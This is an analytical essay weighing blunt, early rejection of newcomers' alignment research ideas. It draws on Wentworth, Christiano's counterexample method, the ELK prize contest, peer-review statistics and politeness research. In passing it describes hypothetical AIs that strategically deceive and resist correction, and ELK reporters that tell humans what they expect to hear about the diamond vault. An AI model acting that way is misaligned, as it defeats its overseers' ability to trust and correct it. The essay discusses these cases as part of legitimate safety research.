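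Two imaginary newcomers in the same post complicate the argument. Alice spends a few months on the vault problem, correctly realises that she is getting nowhere, and moves into technical governance with a much better understanding of why the problem is hard. Bob spends his months on debate, a scheme in which AIs argue in front of a human judge. He produces some small results and carries on, though Wentworth thinks he has made no progress on anything that matters. Alice learned from her failure and didn't need a critic to make her stop. Early refutation could help Bob, but he might not accept it. Wentworth thinks that people who flinch from the hard problems will find a new rationalisation as soon as somebody argues them out of the old one.

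Readers disagreed about the post. One later reviewer accused Wentworth of getting checkable facts wrong, including the technical background of MATS participants, while another found his account of flinching insightful. Automating alignment research, the most common of the ideas he considers bad, has serious defenders. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith treats it as especially important in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025). People have to agree that an idea has been refuted before they can count the months that the refutation saves.

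### One counterexample is enough

Early refutation also requires finding the flaw before doing the months of work. In *My research methodology*, Paul Christiano (2021) says he tries to do this by alternating between thinking of a way to train an AI and thinking of a plausible story in which that method produces an AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction. One such story is enough for him to rule the method out. He thinks this can be much faster than studying real systems, because it is often easier to think of one way an algorithm could fail than to work out how it will behave in practice.

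When the alignment researcher Rohin Shah asked how compelling such a story had to be, Christiano answered that he has "a pretty low bar", because he treats a story as plausible until someone proves it implausible.

A refutation can also fail. Christiano describes considering a method that searches for a model of the world which a human can understand and use to predict what a camera will show. His first counterexample was a model that simulates everything atom by atom. The human could read the camera's pictures off the simulation without learning how the atoms relate to anything people care about. He soon realised that this was impossible, because the simulation would have to include the computer running it. He then tried a less extreme counterexample, in which the model's concepts are only stranger or simpler than ours, and the method still failed. A newcomer who had received the first counterexample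 in a one-line reply could have correctly rejected it and still mistakenly believed that the method worked.

Christiano hasn't always dropped his own ideas so fast. Iterated amplification, one of his best-known proposals, uses AI assistants to help people judge what a more capable AI is doing. He remembers discussing a hard case for it in about 2016, in which people who know only one language have to supervise translation into another. But until mid-2017 he still thought something like the method might work without too many big changes. "Dropping" a proposal can also mean keeping most of it, since, as he told Shah, there is no clean line between a big change to an algorithm and a new one.

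In the vault report, Christiano and colleagues use each failure to design the next proposal, working on paper without training any models. After the reporter trained on easy cases fails, the builder suggests having a person operate the vault, since that person knows which tricks they used and can label the results correctly. The breaker replies that a bad reporter could learn to spot any trick a human might think of and still miss the ones that only the AI understands. The builder then adds AI assistants to teach people more. The breaker supposes that teaching people everything the vault's AI knows would take far more computing power than training the AI did.

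This standard is a risky way to decide how to spend the next six months. A newcomer who drops an idea only because it fails in one conceivable world may not have saved any time.

### A contest for early ideas

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center invited the public to take the builder's role and propose solutions to ELK. *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 for any proposal that got past all the counterexamples published so far. A proposal that the centre hadn't considered could earn $50,000 if it seemed promising enough or took a new idea to refute. Entrants could send in a rough outline first, and the centre would try to reply with something like "This qualifies", "We aren't easily able to understand this proposal at all" or the blunt but not harsh "This definitely doesn't qualify".

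In the first round, the Alignment Research Center evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000 to eight of them. By the end, it had received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. More than 70 per cent of the proposals won nothing.

The entries give some support to Wentworth's claim that people converge on the same ideas. The centre's researchers had already considered most of the approaches, and admitted they had underestimated how much the proposals would overlap. They could answer about 90 per cent of the entries by grouping them into some sixteen families and responding to each family as a whole.

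One family of proposals would reward the reporter when its answers varied a lot with the internal state of the vault's AI. A reporter that merely imitates a human gives the same answer whether the diamond is real or the camera is showing a fake, so the reward ought to favour honesty. The centre objected that a bad reporter could use the AI's internal state to pick at random among the stories a human might believe, so its answers would vary without being any more honest. The centre had to write this objection only once, and anyone who reads it can avoid spending a month on any version of the scheme.

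The centre also paid for ideas it had refuted. Before the contest, it had published one or two counterexamples to each of four people's proposals, and it then gave three of those people retroactive prizes of $2,000 to $5,000. It warned that the lack of a prize didn't consistently indicate a proposal's value. The months someone spends on a failed idea aren't necessarily wasted if the idea forces the person refuting it to find a new argument.

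Short verdicts left some entrants with questions. Under *Prizes for ELK proposals*, one entrant posted several rough "stub" proposals, which the centre had judged to be broadly covered by existing counterexamples, and asked why they didn't qualify. In another case, the quick verdict didn't save either side much time. After the results came out, an entrant argued in a long series of comments that the centre had put a proposal in the wrong family. The judge who replied admitted misremembering the proposal, agreed that it seemed more promising than some similar schemes, and eventually sketched a counterexample.

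Quick refutation narrowed the search considerably, but nobody solved the problem. After about nine months of work on it, Mark Xu, who co-wrote the report, thought he and his colleagues had mostly ruled out a simple trick. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a later plan to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe and train the model until the estimate is acceptably small.

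### Looking for failure first

The case for early refutation applies to research in general. In *Research as a stochastic decision process* (2018), the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt recommends it for any project with many uncertain parts. He used to do the easy parts first, and often had to throw them away when he reached the hard part and met a fundamental obstacle. After more than a year of little progress, he switched to doing whatever was most informative per unit of time, and finished a project every four months on average. He had made other changes too, so the improvement was not due to the new order of work alone.

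Suppose a project has a 12-hour step that succeeds 90 per cent of the time and a 2-hour step that succeeds 65 per cent of the time. Doing the long step first saves 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 hours on average, because the researcher can skip the short step if the long one fails. Doing the short step first saves 0.35 × 12 = 4.2 hours on average.

Steinhardt's other method is to calculate how quickly each step reveals failures. If a step takes time t, succeeds with probability p, and is equally likely to go wrong at any moment, its failure rate is −ln(p)/t. That rate is about 0.009 an hour for the long step and 0.215 for the short one, so the short, doubtful step should again go first. Asking a senior researcher about an early idea takes a few hours at most and often reveals a failure, so it should also come before six months of programming.

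However, Steinhardt doesn't rule an idea out just because "this doesn't seem like it will work." He treats that feeling as weak evidence, much less reliable than a solid argument that the approach is doomed. When he feels pessimistic, he tries to prove that the idea can't work, and if he fails, he often becomes more optimistic than before.

He also warns against reading too much into one failed attempt, which may have tested only 0.1 per cent of the ways to carry out an idea. He once spent months on several approaches to a problem before realising that they were all failing for the same reason, which he could have worked out a couple of weeks in. A senior researcher who had named that reason would have saved him those months, but one who had written only "This won't work" might have stopped the first approach and left him to start a second that would fail for the same reason.

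Steinhardt mostly describes how to criticise his own ideas, so he doesn't have to persuade anyone else. A senior researcher has to persuade a newcomer to act on the criticism, and may be wrong about an idea the newcomer understands better.

### Counting the months

A simple formula gives the average number of months gained by a quick verdict:

**net months = h[bsT − (1 − b)fV] − c − qL**

| Symbol | Meaning |
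|---|---|
| b | the chance that the idea is bad |
| s | the chance that the critic rejects a bad idea |
| T | the months the newcomer would otherwise waste on a bad idea |
| f | the chance that the critic rejects a good idea |
| V | the months of work that a good idea is worth |
| h | the chance that the newcomer heeds the verdict |
| c | the cost of the critic's time, in months |
| q | the chance that the reply makes the newcomer give up altogether |
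| L | the months lost if that happens |

The first term in the bracket is the time saved by correctly rejecting bad ideas, and the second is the value lost by wrongly rejecting good ones. Both depend on the newcomer listening, so h multiplies them. The other two losses, the critic's time and the chance of driving the newcomer away, are outside the bracket because they don't depend on whether the newcomer drops the idea.

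Suppose the critic rejects 80 per cent of bad ideas and 30 per cent of good ones. Suppose also that a bad idea wastes 6 months and a good one is worth 100 months.

| Chance the idea is bad | Months saved, bsT | Months lost, (1 − b)fV | Bracket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.95 × 0.8 × 6 = 4.56 | 0.05 × 0.3 × 100 = 1.50 | +3.06 |
| 80% | 0.80 × 0.8 × 6 = 3.84 | 0.20 × 0.3 × 100 = 6.00 | −2.16 |

The critic is equally good in both rows, and most of the ideas are bad in both, but in the second row quick verdicts do more harm than good. The break-even point is about 86 per cent. The claim that most newcomers' ideas are bad therefore doesn't by itself justify rejecting them quickly. Whether quick rejection helps also depends on how often the critic is wrong and how much a good idea is worth, and nobody has measured either very well.

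Wentworth's argument works best for familiar ideas. If fifty people have already proposed something and a few are working on it, little is lost when a critic wrongly turns away the fifty-first, so V is small. Wentworth similarly advises people in his comments to dismiss ideas that look unlikely to work, especially if one or two others are already looking closer. But a new idea could be worth far more than 100 months. Even if 95 per cent of ideas are bad, the bracket is negative when a good one is worth more than 304 months.

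T may also be smaller than it looks. If half of the six months would have taught the newcomer something useful, as Alice's did, only three are wasted, and the bracket in the first row falls from 3.06 to 0.78. Saving months also helps only if the newcomer has a better use for them, which may be more likely now than it used to be. A commenter in *Simon Lermen's Shortform* thinks most senior researchers now have more good ideas than they can execute. If so, a newcomer who drops a bad idea could take up one of theirs.

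Under the formula, earlier feedback is worth more because a verdict can save only the months that the newcomer hasn't yet spent. If the critic in the first row replies four months late, T falls from 6 to 2 and the bracketed term from 3.06 to 0.02, so nearly all the benefit is lost.

A short delay can still be worthwhile if it makes the critic more accurate. Take the second row, where 80 per cent of ideas are bad, and suppose the newcomer spends a month working out the details, after which the critic rejects only 10 per cent of good ideas instead of 30 per cent. The months saved fall from 3.84 to 3.2, but the months lost fall from 6 to 2, so the bracket rises from −2.16 to +1.2. The best time to reply is as soon as the critic understands the idea well enough to judge it, which may be a little later than the same afternoon.

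### What the wording can change

The wording of a reply can change only h, c and q. The values of b, T and V depend on the idea and on when the reply arrives, while s and f depend on a judgement the critic makes before choosing how to phrase it. Bluntness therefore saves months only if it makes newcomers more likely to heed the verdict, takes less of the critic's time, or makes newcomers less likely to give up.

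The critic's time matters least of the three. Three minutes spent on courtesy is about 0.0003 of a 160-hour working month. Even if a senior researcher's time is worth a hundred times as much as a newcomer's, that is equivalent to only 0.03 months of the newcomer's time. In the first row, a one-percentage-point rise in the chance that the newcomer listens would be worth as much.

The effect on newcomers matters far more. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that blunt wording raises h from 70 to 90 per cent because nobody can mistake the verdict. In the first row, that saves about 0.6 months per idea. If the field loses 24 months of work whenever a newcomer gives up, that saving disappears once bluntness drives away an extra 2.6 newcomers in every hundred. A defender of blunt feedback therefore needs evidence about how people understand and react to criticism, which the time saved by early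 refutation doesn't provide.

In the second row, critics are wrong often enough that their verdicts do harm on average, so clearer feedback makes things worse. Raising h from 70 to 90 per cent loses about 0.4 months per idea, before counting anyone who gives up.

Giving a reason can help newcomers ignore mistaken rejections, which bluntness alone can't do. The formula assumes that newcomers are equally likely to heed correct and mistaken rejections, which is roughly true when the critic writes only "This won't work". If the critic explains the flaw, a newcomer with a good idea has a chance to notice that the explanation is wrong. Suppose newcomers in the second row heed 80 per cent of correct rejections but only 30 per cent of mistaken ones. The verdicts then gain about 1.3 months per idea, whereas bare verdicts lose about 1.7 if newcomers heed 80 per cent of both kinds.

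## How often a quick rejection is wrong

Early refutation saves months only if critics rarely reject good ideas. The 30 per cent error rate in the earlier examples was invented, and nobody has measured the real rate for alignment. The closest evidence comes from machine learning, where experts have been bad at predicting which ideas will work.

A false rejection is a negative verdict on an idea that would have proved worth pursuing. False rejections are hard to observe because a dropped idea leaves no result to compare with the verdict. When a critic wrongly encourages a bad idea, the mistake becomes clear after the newcomer has spent six months on it. But a senior researcher could turn away two hundred newcomers, ten of them with good ideas, and sincerely recall no mistakes.

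A high success rate would be weak evidence of a critic's judgment. If 95 per cent of early ideas are bad, a critic who rejects every idea is right 95 per cent of the time without reading any of them.

Better records exist for journals, because authors usually send a rejected paper somewhere else. *The Validity of Peer Review in a General Medicine Journal* reports that 73 per cent of the 331 papers rejected by one such journal later appeared in others. Papers that the editors had sent to reviewers before rejecting were 1.5 times as likely to appear as those rejected without review, so the quick rejections did tend to pick out weaker papers. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* found that rejected manuscripts received only 40.3 per cent as many citations as the median paper in the journals that eventually published them, which also suggests that the editors' and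 reviewers' judgments had some merit. Unlike these authors, a newcomer who drops an idea after one discouraging comment has no finished paper and no other journals to try.

### The exchange under Wentworth's post

In a comment on Wentworth's 2022 post about newcomers' bad ideas, a reader called moridinamael worried that people drop ideas because they are not guaranteed to work, rather than because they are guaranteed to fail. Perhaps no idea is guaranteed to work, in which case the field would end up with a pile of undeveloped ideas, each abandoned when somebody found one possible way for it to fail.

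Wentworth (replying as johnswentworth) accepted that this could happen in principle, but he thought the impression mostly came from two misunderstandings. The first is about robustness. A new domain always contains surprises that nobody has thought of, so a plan that fails at the first surprise will fail. When a critic says "your strategy fails in case X", newcomers often answer that X is unlikely. Wentworth thinks they should ask whether X is one example of a broad class of failures.

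In the second misunderstanding, people say that nobody knows whether something will work when there is plenty of real-world evidence about close analogues. That evidence is harder to present than the result of an official experiment, and Wentworth thinks people mistake this difficulty for uncertainty.

The point about robustness seems right, but critics should say in a sentence what broad class of problems a flaw represents. If they can't, they may have found only an odd case. In the example of the second AI, the hidden flaw represents everything that human checkers can't confirm, which is a broad class. The point about evidence is harder to assess, because evidence that is hard to set out is also hard for others to check.

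Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, thought it was very difficult to reason correctly without official experiments, and that the alignment community dismissed potentially useful ideas too quickly and often for the wrong reasons. His example was rewarding an AI for making you smile. Pope agreed that this was a terrible idea and would probably fail, but he didn't think anyone had given a clear, mechanistic reason why it had to fail.

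Wentworth replied that nobody will ever prove beyond doubt that an idea works or fails, and that this hardly matters for decisions. He therefore advised people to dismiss ideas that are unlikely to work and leave them to one or two others, who keep the field's bets from being too correlated.

This is a reasonable way to allocate effort, but calling an idea a poor bet is different from saying it will fail. The policy also needs somebody to track how many people are working on each idea. A senior researcher answering a newcomer in private may not know whether the one or two people exist, and if every senior researcher assumes they do, the idea may end up with nobody working on it.

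Radford Neal's worry, that newcomers get used to accepting a mentor's flawed reasons, also applies to the standard refutations. The field might need someone to notice that the usual objection to an old idea is wrong more than it needs a new idea. GeneSmith, another commenter, added that the most talented students would compete for places on any programme that looked like a fast track. The people best able to find the error would then already have heard a plausible explanation of why the objection was right.

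Wentworth answers that he gives few verdicts to the people he mentors. This addresses his own teaching, but it doesn't help to defend senior researchers who do give verdicts.

Evan Hubinger (evhub) rejected the label "bad ideas" because he saw the ideas on the list as whole research topics, though he agreed that nobody yet knew how to make them work. So two experienced researchers looking at the same list might have given a newcomer different advice. If the newcomer had proposed training a second AI to find flaws, Wentworth might have advised dropping the idea, while Hubinger might have advised narrowing it.

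### Testing experts' predictions

Measuring false rejections requires carrying out ideas that experts dislike as well as ideas they like. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) did this in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* with 43 ideas about language models, 19 from human researchers and 24 from an AI system. Reviewers had already rated the written proposals. The team then recruited 43 researchers, let them choose topics, and randomly assigned each an idea from their chosen topics. They spent an average of 103 hours each running the experiments and writing a short paper. Then 58 reviewers rated the finished projects without knowing whether a person or an AI had come up with the idea.

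The early ratings barely predicted the later ones. The correlation between early and later overall ratings was 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. For ratings of how well the method would work, it was 0.02 for human ideas and 0.17 for AI ideas.

Reviewers erred mostly by being too optimistic, especially about the AI's ideas, whose average overall rating fell from 5.4 to 3.4 out of 10 once there were results to review. The human ideas fell only from 4.6 to 4.0. Many reviewers of the proposals had assumed that the experiments would succeed. With results in hand, reviewers noticed missing comparisons and high running costs. This partly supports blunt critics, since it suggests that proposals usually look better than they are. But a critic who kept the top half of these ideas and rejected the rest would have done little better than chance.

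The correlations are also very imprecise. With 19 ideas, a measured correlation of 0.16 is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.3 to 0.6. The later ratings were opinions too, and noise in either set of ratings pushes the correlation towards zero. All the ideas were new ways of prompting a model, which take far fewer resources to test than most research ideas.

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked 25 experts which of two methods had scored higher on a set of benchmarks. They assigned five experts to each of five topics, including alignment, and took the majority vote of the five on each pair. Each expert spent about nine minutes on a judgement, which is probably close to the time a newcomer can expect from a busy senior researcher.

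| Who predicted | Correct on 45 pairs |
|---|---|
| Majority of five experts | 48.9% |
| Best expert in each topic | 60.0% |
| GPT-4.1, trained on 6,000 earlier pairs | 64.4% |

Guessing would get 50 per cent, and even the 60 per cent overstates the experts' accuracy, because Wen and colleagues picked the best ones by their scores on the same pairs. On the full set of 1,585 pairs, the trained model got 77 per cent, while the leading models of the time, without this training, did no better than guessing.

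There are several reasons to be careful with the experts' startling score. Wen and colleagues chose the 45 pairs as a challenging subset, and with so few pairs the experts' true accuracy could be anywhere from about 35 to 63 per cent. Both methods in each pair also came from the research literature, so somebody had already thought them worth building and testing, and ranking two such methods is probably harder than recognising a hopeless idea.

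The experts also agreed with each other less than it seems. Individual votes matched the majority 75 per cent of the time, but each expert's own vote counts towards the majority, so even five people tossing coins would match their own majority 69 per cent of the time. The little the experts had in common may not have helped them. When Wen and colleagues picked out pairs in which the more mathematically complex idea had lost, the experts often chose that idea.

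### Two committees and the same papers

Peer review provides much more data, although it concerns finished papers. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, gave about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), who ran the 2014 experiment as programme chairs, revisited it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) reported the 2021 experiment and compared it with the first in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*.

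| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which they disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Chance that a second committee would reject an accepted paper | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Chance that a second committee would accept a rejected paper | 17.5% | 14.9% |

Rejections look far more reliable than acceptances, in large part because committees reject most papers. The 2021 committees accepted only 22.7 per cent of these papers, so even a committee choosing at random at that rate would have turned down most of what the other had rejected. A paper rejected by one committee had a 14.9 per cent chance of acceptance by the other, compared with 22.7 per cent for all papers, so a rejection was some evidence against a paper, but not much. Senior alignment researchers who reject nearly every idea will also agree with each other most of the time, whether or not they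 can tell good ideas from bad ones.

When two committees disagree about a paper, the stricter one may still have been right. Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the people in charge of the disputed papers why the committees had disagreed. In 48 per cent of the answers, they said the paper was borderline and could have gone either way. In other cases, one committee had found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof, so the rejection was presumably right. They conceded that the other committee had made the better decision in only 7 per cent of the answers.

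Cortes and Lawrence also looked at how the 2014 papers fared over the next seven years. They found no correlation between reviewers' quality scores and later citations among accepted papers, and a weak correlation of 0.22 among the 680 of 1,264 rejected papers they traced. They concluded that reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. One rejected paper has more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

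More recent data support this. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) covers 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences between 2017 and 2025. Independent reviewers agreed on which of two papers was better 61.0 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The method probably understates agreement slightly, because it has to combine scores from different reviewers for different papers.

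### From machine learning to alignment

All of this evidence comes from work that somebody could test or at least finish. Some alignment research is like that, but much of it is conceptual, and quick rejections of conceptual work could be wrong more often or less often.

The rate of wrong rejections could be higher because critics get so little feedback. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes tasks as fuzzy if reasonable experts may disagree on them. It lists judging whether a research direction is worth pursuing as a fuzzy task on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Researchers in other sciences often correct such errors by testing ideas. In alignment, the decisive test could be the release of a dangerous system. A senior researcher may therefore have judged ideas for ten years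 without learning which judgements were wrong.

Research judgement is much easier to measure when results arrive quickly. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), 24 human experts and 20 AI models chose experiments for machine-learning problems while a separate AI wrote the code. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best human attempts with less than half the computing time. But Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately picked tasks that were easy to verify and gave quick feedback, and participants could change course after every result. A critic responding to an early alignment idea gets only one try and usually has no result to check it against.

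However, many rejections in alignment are arguments rather than forecasts. The experts in Wen and colleagues' study had to guess the outcome of an experiment that depended on many details. When a critic points out that a proposal's second AI earns nothing for reporting hidden flaws, the newcomer can check each step of the argument. This is closer to finding an error in a proof than to predicting a benchmark score. Newcomers' ideas probably also vary more in quality than conference papers do, and NeurIPS reviewers were best at judging weak papers.

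I can't give a reliable number for how often quick rejections are wrong. But it seems fairly clear that false rejections should be rare when a critic gives a specific argument against a familiar idea, and much more common when a critic has only a feeling that an unfamiliar idea isn't promising.

The most common idea on Wentworth's list, training an AI to help align AI, is now a leading plan in the field, and laboratories already use it. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of its Claude model worked on getting a strong model to learn from a weaker one. They closed 97 per cent of the performance gap, where two human researchers had closed 23 per cent. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had AI agents reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and sycophancy. Experienced researchers had proposed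 ideas for seven of the ten, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, although the humans had no chance to revise theirs. This suggests that "bad idea" was a false rejection, but adoption doesn't prove it. Laboratories can adopt a method because it is fast and cheap, and these agents worked on problems with a score to improve. The best method from the first experiment made no statistically significant difference on a production model, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #194*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. Bowkis and colleagues fear that automated research will produce convincing but mistaken safety assessments where people can't check the work. The idea could succeed on problems that have a benchmark and still fail on those that worry Wentworth most.

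### Making a wrong rejection less costly

Critics can't avoid every false rejection, but they can make the mistakes easier to find. In *Checkability and the Editorial Gate*, Nikolić (2026) discusses a similar problem at journals, where a single editor may reject a paper quickly without giving a reason. He accepts that editors have to reject papers quickly because reviewers' time is scarce. But he wants them to record a specific basis for each decision, measure how consistent their decisions are, and let others challenge them.

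A reason helps a newcomer catch a mistaken rejection only if it is specific enough to be shown wrong, and "not promising" is almost impossible to argue with. If the critic gives the reason publicly, someone else can find the mistake years later, which partly addresses Neal's worry.

Stating a confidence level also helps. "I'm 95 per cent sure" and "I'm 60 per cent sure" are equally blunt, but a newcomer should treat them very differently. In the 2014 NeurIPS data, reviewers' confidence in their own reviews predicted an accepted paper's citations better than their quality scores did. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers felt surer about clearly written papers. A critic's low confidence may therefore mean that the proposal is unclear rather than bad, which the newcomer can fix by rewriting it.

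An independent second opinion can prevent many wrong rejections. Suppose each critic rejects 30 per cent of good ideas and 80 per cent of bad ones, and the newcomer drops an idea only when two critics reject it. The newcomer then drops only 9 per cent of good ideas, but also only 64 per cent of bad ones. Critics who share assumptions provide much less protection. Cortes and Lawrence argue that, if reviewers are going to make errors, some inconsistency is useful because it stops them from rejecting the same kind of paper every time. A newcomer with an unusual idea should probably take it next to someone who disagrees with the first critic about how to do alignment.

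A training programme could also measure its own errors using Si and colleagues' method. Each year it would pick a few rejected proposals at random, pay people to work on them for a month, and compare the results with the verdicts. This would waste some months, and a handful of projects would give only a rough estimate, but that would be better than having no estimate, as is the case now.

The easiest improvement is for critics to distinguish "this fails" from "I would not bet on this". If the critic has shown that an idea fails, the newcomer needs to repair it or drop it. If the critic merely wouldn't bet on it, the newcomer can ask what the odds are, who else is working on it, and whether some unusual skill of their own makes it a better bet for them. Wentworth's argument for dismissing unlikely ideas supports only the second verdict, but "This won't work" sounds like the first. Critics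 could instead say "I wouldn't bet on this", which is just as short and blunt.

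## Whether polite wording hides the verdict

A senior researcher can decide that an idea is hopeless and still send a reply that makes it sound promising. "Interesting direction, though I wonder about deception" might come from someone who would drop the idea today. A newcomer who takes it as encouragement keeps working on the idea, so the early refutation saves no time. The argument from clarity is that politeness often hides what critics think, so they should state their verdict outright.

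Unlike the arguments from scarce time and saved months, this one is directly about wording. Newcomers can't heed a verdict they haven't noticed.

### Davis on social grace

Zack M. Davis (2023) argues in *Lack of Social Grace Is an Epistemic Virtue* that politeness is largely a way of hiding information that somebody doesn't want revealed, which is why people distinguish an honest opinion from what someone says when they are "just being polite". He adds that ideal honest reasoners, who revise their beliefs strictly by the rules of probability, would have no social graces, so people who try to imitate them will tend to be less polite than most people expect.

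Davis takes his first example from the film *The Invention of Lying*, set in a world where everyone says exactly what they think. A woman on a dinner date takes a call from her mother and describes the man, in front of him, as unattractive, badly paid and a bit fat. In our world this would be cruel. Davis asks why the man in the film should mind, since she thinks these things whether or not he hears them. In decision theory, information never has negative value for an ideal agent, because the agent can always ignore it and do what they would have done without it.

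Niels Bohr was one of the most famous physicists alive when he visited Los Alamos, where scientists were building the first atomic bomb. Before meeting the senior staff again, he sent for Richard Feynman, who was then very junior. For two hours Bohr suggested ways to make the bomb more efficient, and Feynman told him which ones wouldn't work. Bohr's son later explained that Feynman was the only person there who wasn't afraid to tell Bohr when his ideas were crazy.

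Davis calls a lack of grace an "epistemic" virtue, meaning that it helps people reach accurate beliefs, but accepts that it probably isn't great in ordinary life. He also admits that, unlike the people in the film, we experience bad news as a bad event even when it only tells us how things already were, and we benefit when others think too well of us.

The Feynman story supports frankness, but it fits newcomers poorly. The other physicists hid their opinions because Bohr was eminent, whereas no senior researcher is afraid of a newcomer. Feynman also stayed for two hours and told Bohr when an idea sounded better. Bohr valued hearing what was wrong with his ideas, and would presumably have valued it just as much from someone more polite.

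One LessWrong reviewer complained that the essay never makes clear which social graces it means. The reviewer thought the claim would be much easier to defend if it covered only those that hide information. The reviewer also doubted that people get closer to ideal reasoning by leaving out whatever an ideal reasoner would leave out. A person trying to imitate an ideal reasoner still needs to stop and think, even though the ideal reasoner wouldn't.

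### Polite codes and boring horses

Other readers replied that much polite wording hides nothing. "Passed on" means "dead", they said, and misleads nobody. A man who hears that a woman is a little out of his league is supposed to know the convention and infer what is meant. Davis answered that people use such codes so that some listeners will understand and others won't, as when someone hints at a bribe. He argued that people who say nobody was really fooled are overlooking those who were.

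Polite wording often hides the verdict from newcomers. Suppose one critic writes "Interesting direction, though I wonder about deception" only about ideas they would drop, and another writes it only about ideas they like apart from one gap. Colleagues who have known both critics for years will read each of them correctly, but they are also the people who need the feedback least. A newcomer hearing from either critic for the first time can't tell whether the comment is a rejection or a suggestion.

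In a different reply, posted on LessWrong in November 2025, the writer treats a lack of grace as a lack of skill. The writer remembers asking a schoolmate why she cared about something as boring as horses. She complained to the teachers, and the writer learned nothing about horses. Asking what she liked about them would have been just as honest and would probably have got an answer. The writer therefore sees honesty and grace as separate scales, and guesses that one can be both honest and graceful at least 95 per cent of the time. Some readers objected that this takes effort, at least until it becomes a habit.

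Critics also need answers, because in the builder-breaker method the builder may have a good reply to an objection. A critic who opens by asking why anyone would bother with such an obvious failure is less likely to hear that reply. The question about horses in the story can be asked more kindly without leaving anything out, but a verdict is harder to soften because "drop it" is bad news however the critic phrases it.

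The same writer describes the opposite misunderstanding, in which some critics who loved most of a piece mentioned only one or two flaws, and its author concluded that the whole thing was terrible. Praise can be part of the verdict, so if a senior researcher thinks that an idea fails but that the newcomer has found a good test case, leaving out the test case makes the reply less accurate as well as less kind.

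### "Some people hated your speech"

Bonnefon, Feeney and Villejoubert (2009), in *When some is actually all*, tested how people interpret softened bad news. They asked 53 students in Toulouse to imagine that a club had discussed their poem or recipe in their absence, and that a member then told them some people had loved it, or some people had hated it. Listeners usually take "some" to mean "not all", and 83 per cent of the students ruled out the possibility that everyone had loved it, but only 58 per cent ruled out that everyone had hated it.

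The rest seem to have suspected that the speaker was being kind. In a second experiment, 120 students in Durham rated, from 1 to 10, how likely someone was to say "some" when she knew that all six people had felt the same way. When the remark was about something the student had cooked or organised, the ratings averaged 5.6 for bad news and 4.1 for good news. When it was about something a stranger had done, they averaged 4.3 and 3.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

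The same group found earlier that people also read "possibly" and "probably" as "very likely" when the news is bad. If a critic thinks an idea has a 40 per cent chance of failing and writes that it "might fail", some newcomers will take this literally and others will think the critic is politely saying that it will fail. The critic can avoid this by stating the probability.

Mazzarella, Trouche and colleagues (2018), in *Believing What You're Told*, repeated the test online with a final sample of 292 people and added a question. Participants imagined that they had given a speech at a small political meeting and were telling Denise, who had heard it, that they were thinking of giving it to another group. Denise answered that some people had hated the speech or, in the other version, that some people had loved it.

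| Question | "Some people loved your speech" | "Some people hated your speech" |
|---|---|---|
| Could everybody have felt that way? | 32% yes | 45% yes |
| Does Denise mean that you should give the speech again? | 64% yes | 7% yes |

People disagreed about how bad the speech had been when the criticism was softened, but almost everyone understood the practical message. That criticism still contained the strong word "hated", which "some" doesn't weaken much, while a comment like "Interesting direction, though I wonder about deception" contains no word that strong.

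In a second study, 294 participants knew that Denise had spoken to the whole audience. The share who thought everybody might have loved the speech fell to 12.5 per cent, but 45 per cent still thought everybody might have hated it. Telling people that Denise was well informed made them trust her praise, but not her softened criticism.

Distraction makes people less likely to suspect that polite wording hides a bad verdict. In *Processing Scalar Inferences in Face-Threatening Contexts*, Bonnefon, De Neys and Feeney (2011) gave similar stories to 356 students in Leuven and made half of them remember a pattern of dots while they answered. Among students who had no dots to remember, 55 per cent thought that everyone might have hated the speech or trip. Among those who did, 44 per cent thought so, the same share as for good news. The researchers used only two stories and drew their conclusions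 cautiously. They also found that suspicious readers took longer to answer, but Mazzarella and colleagues found only a weak sign of this, and traced it to the time people spent deciding whether to believe the remark rather than reading it.

In a review of this research, *The Risk of Polite Misunderstandings* (2011), Bonnefon, Feeney and De Neys conclude that politeness takes mental effort to interpret and creates confusion about what the speaker means. This confusion can be useful when little is at stake but dangerous in a cockpit or a clinic, and people are more likely to create it when the stakes are high. They recommend more research on the nonverbal cues that help listeners interpret polite remarks. A newcomer reading a comment in a shared document gets none of those cues.

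### Managers who think they were clear

Critics often don't notice that they have hidden the verdict. In six studies with 1,883 people, Schaerer, Kern and colleagues (2018, *The illusion of transparency in performance appraisals*) found that managers overestimate how accurately employees understand negative feedback, partly because the managers word it indirectly. When the researchers included 11 of their own unpublished studies, the effect was moderate, at 0.43 standard deviations.

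Schaerer and Swaab (2019) describe the research for managers in *Are you sugarcoating your feedback without realizing it?* One study surveyed 173 managers and 566 employees at a multinational non-profit. Employees saw their appraisals as more positive than managers thought they would, and the gap grew as the feedback became more negative.

This is probably the best evidence for the argument from clarity. A senior researcher may believe that "I wonder about deception" conveys a no, and because the newcomer leaves quietly, the researcher never learns that it didn't.

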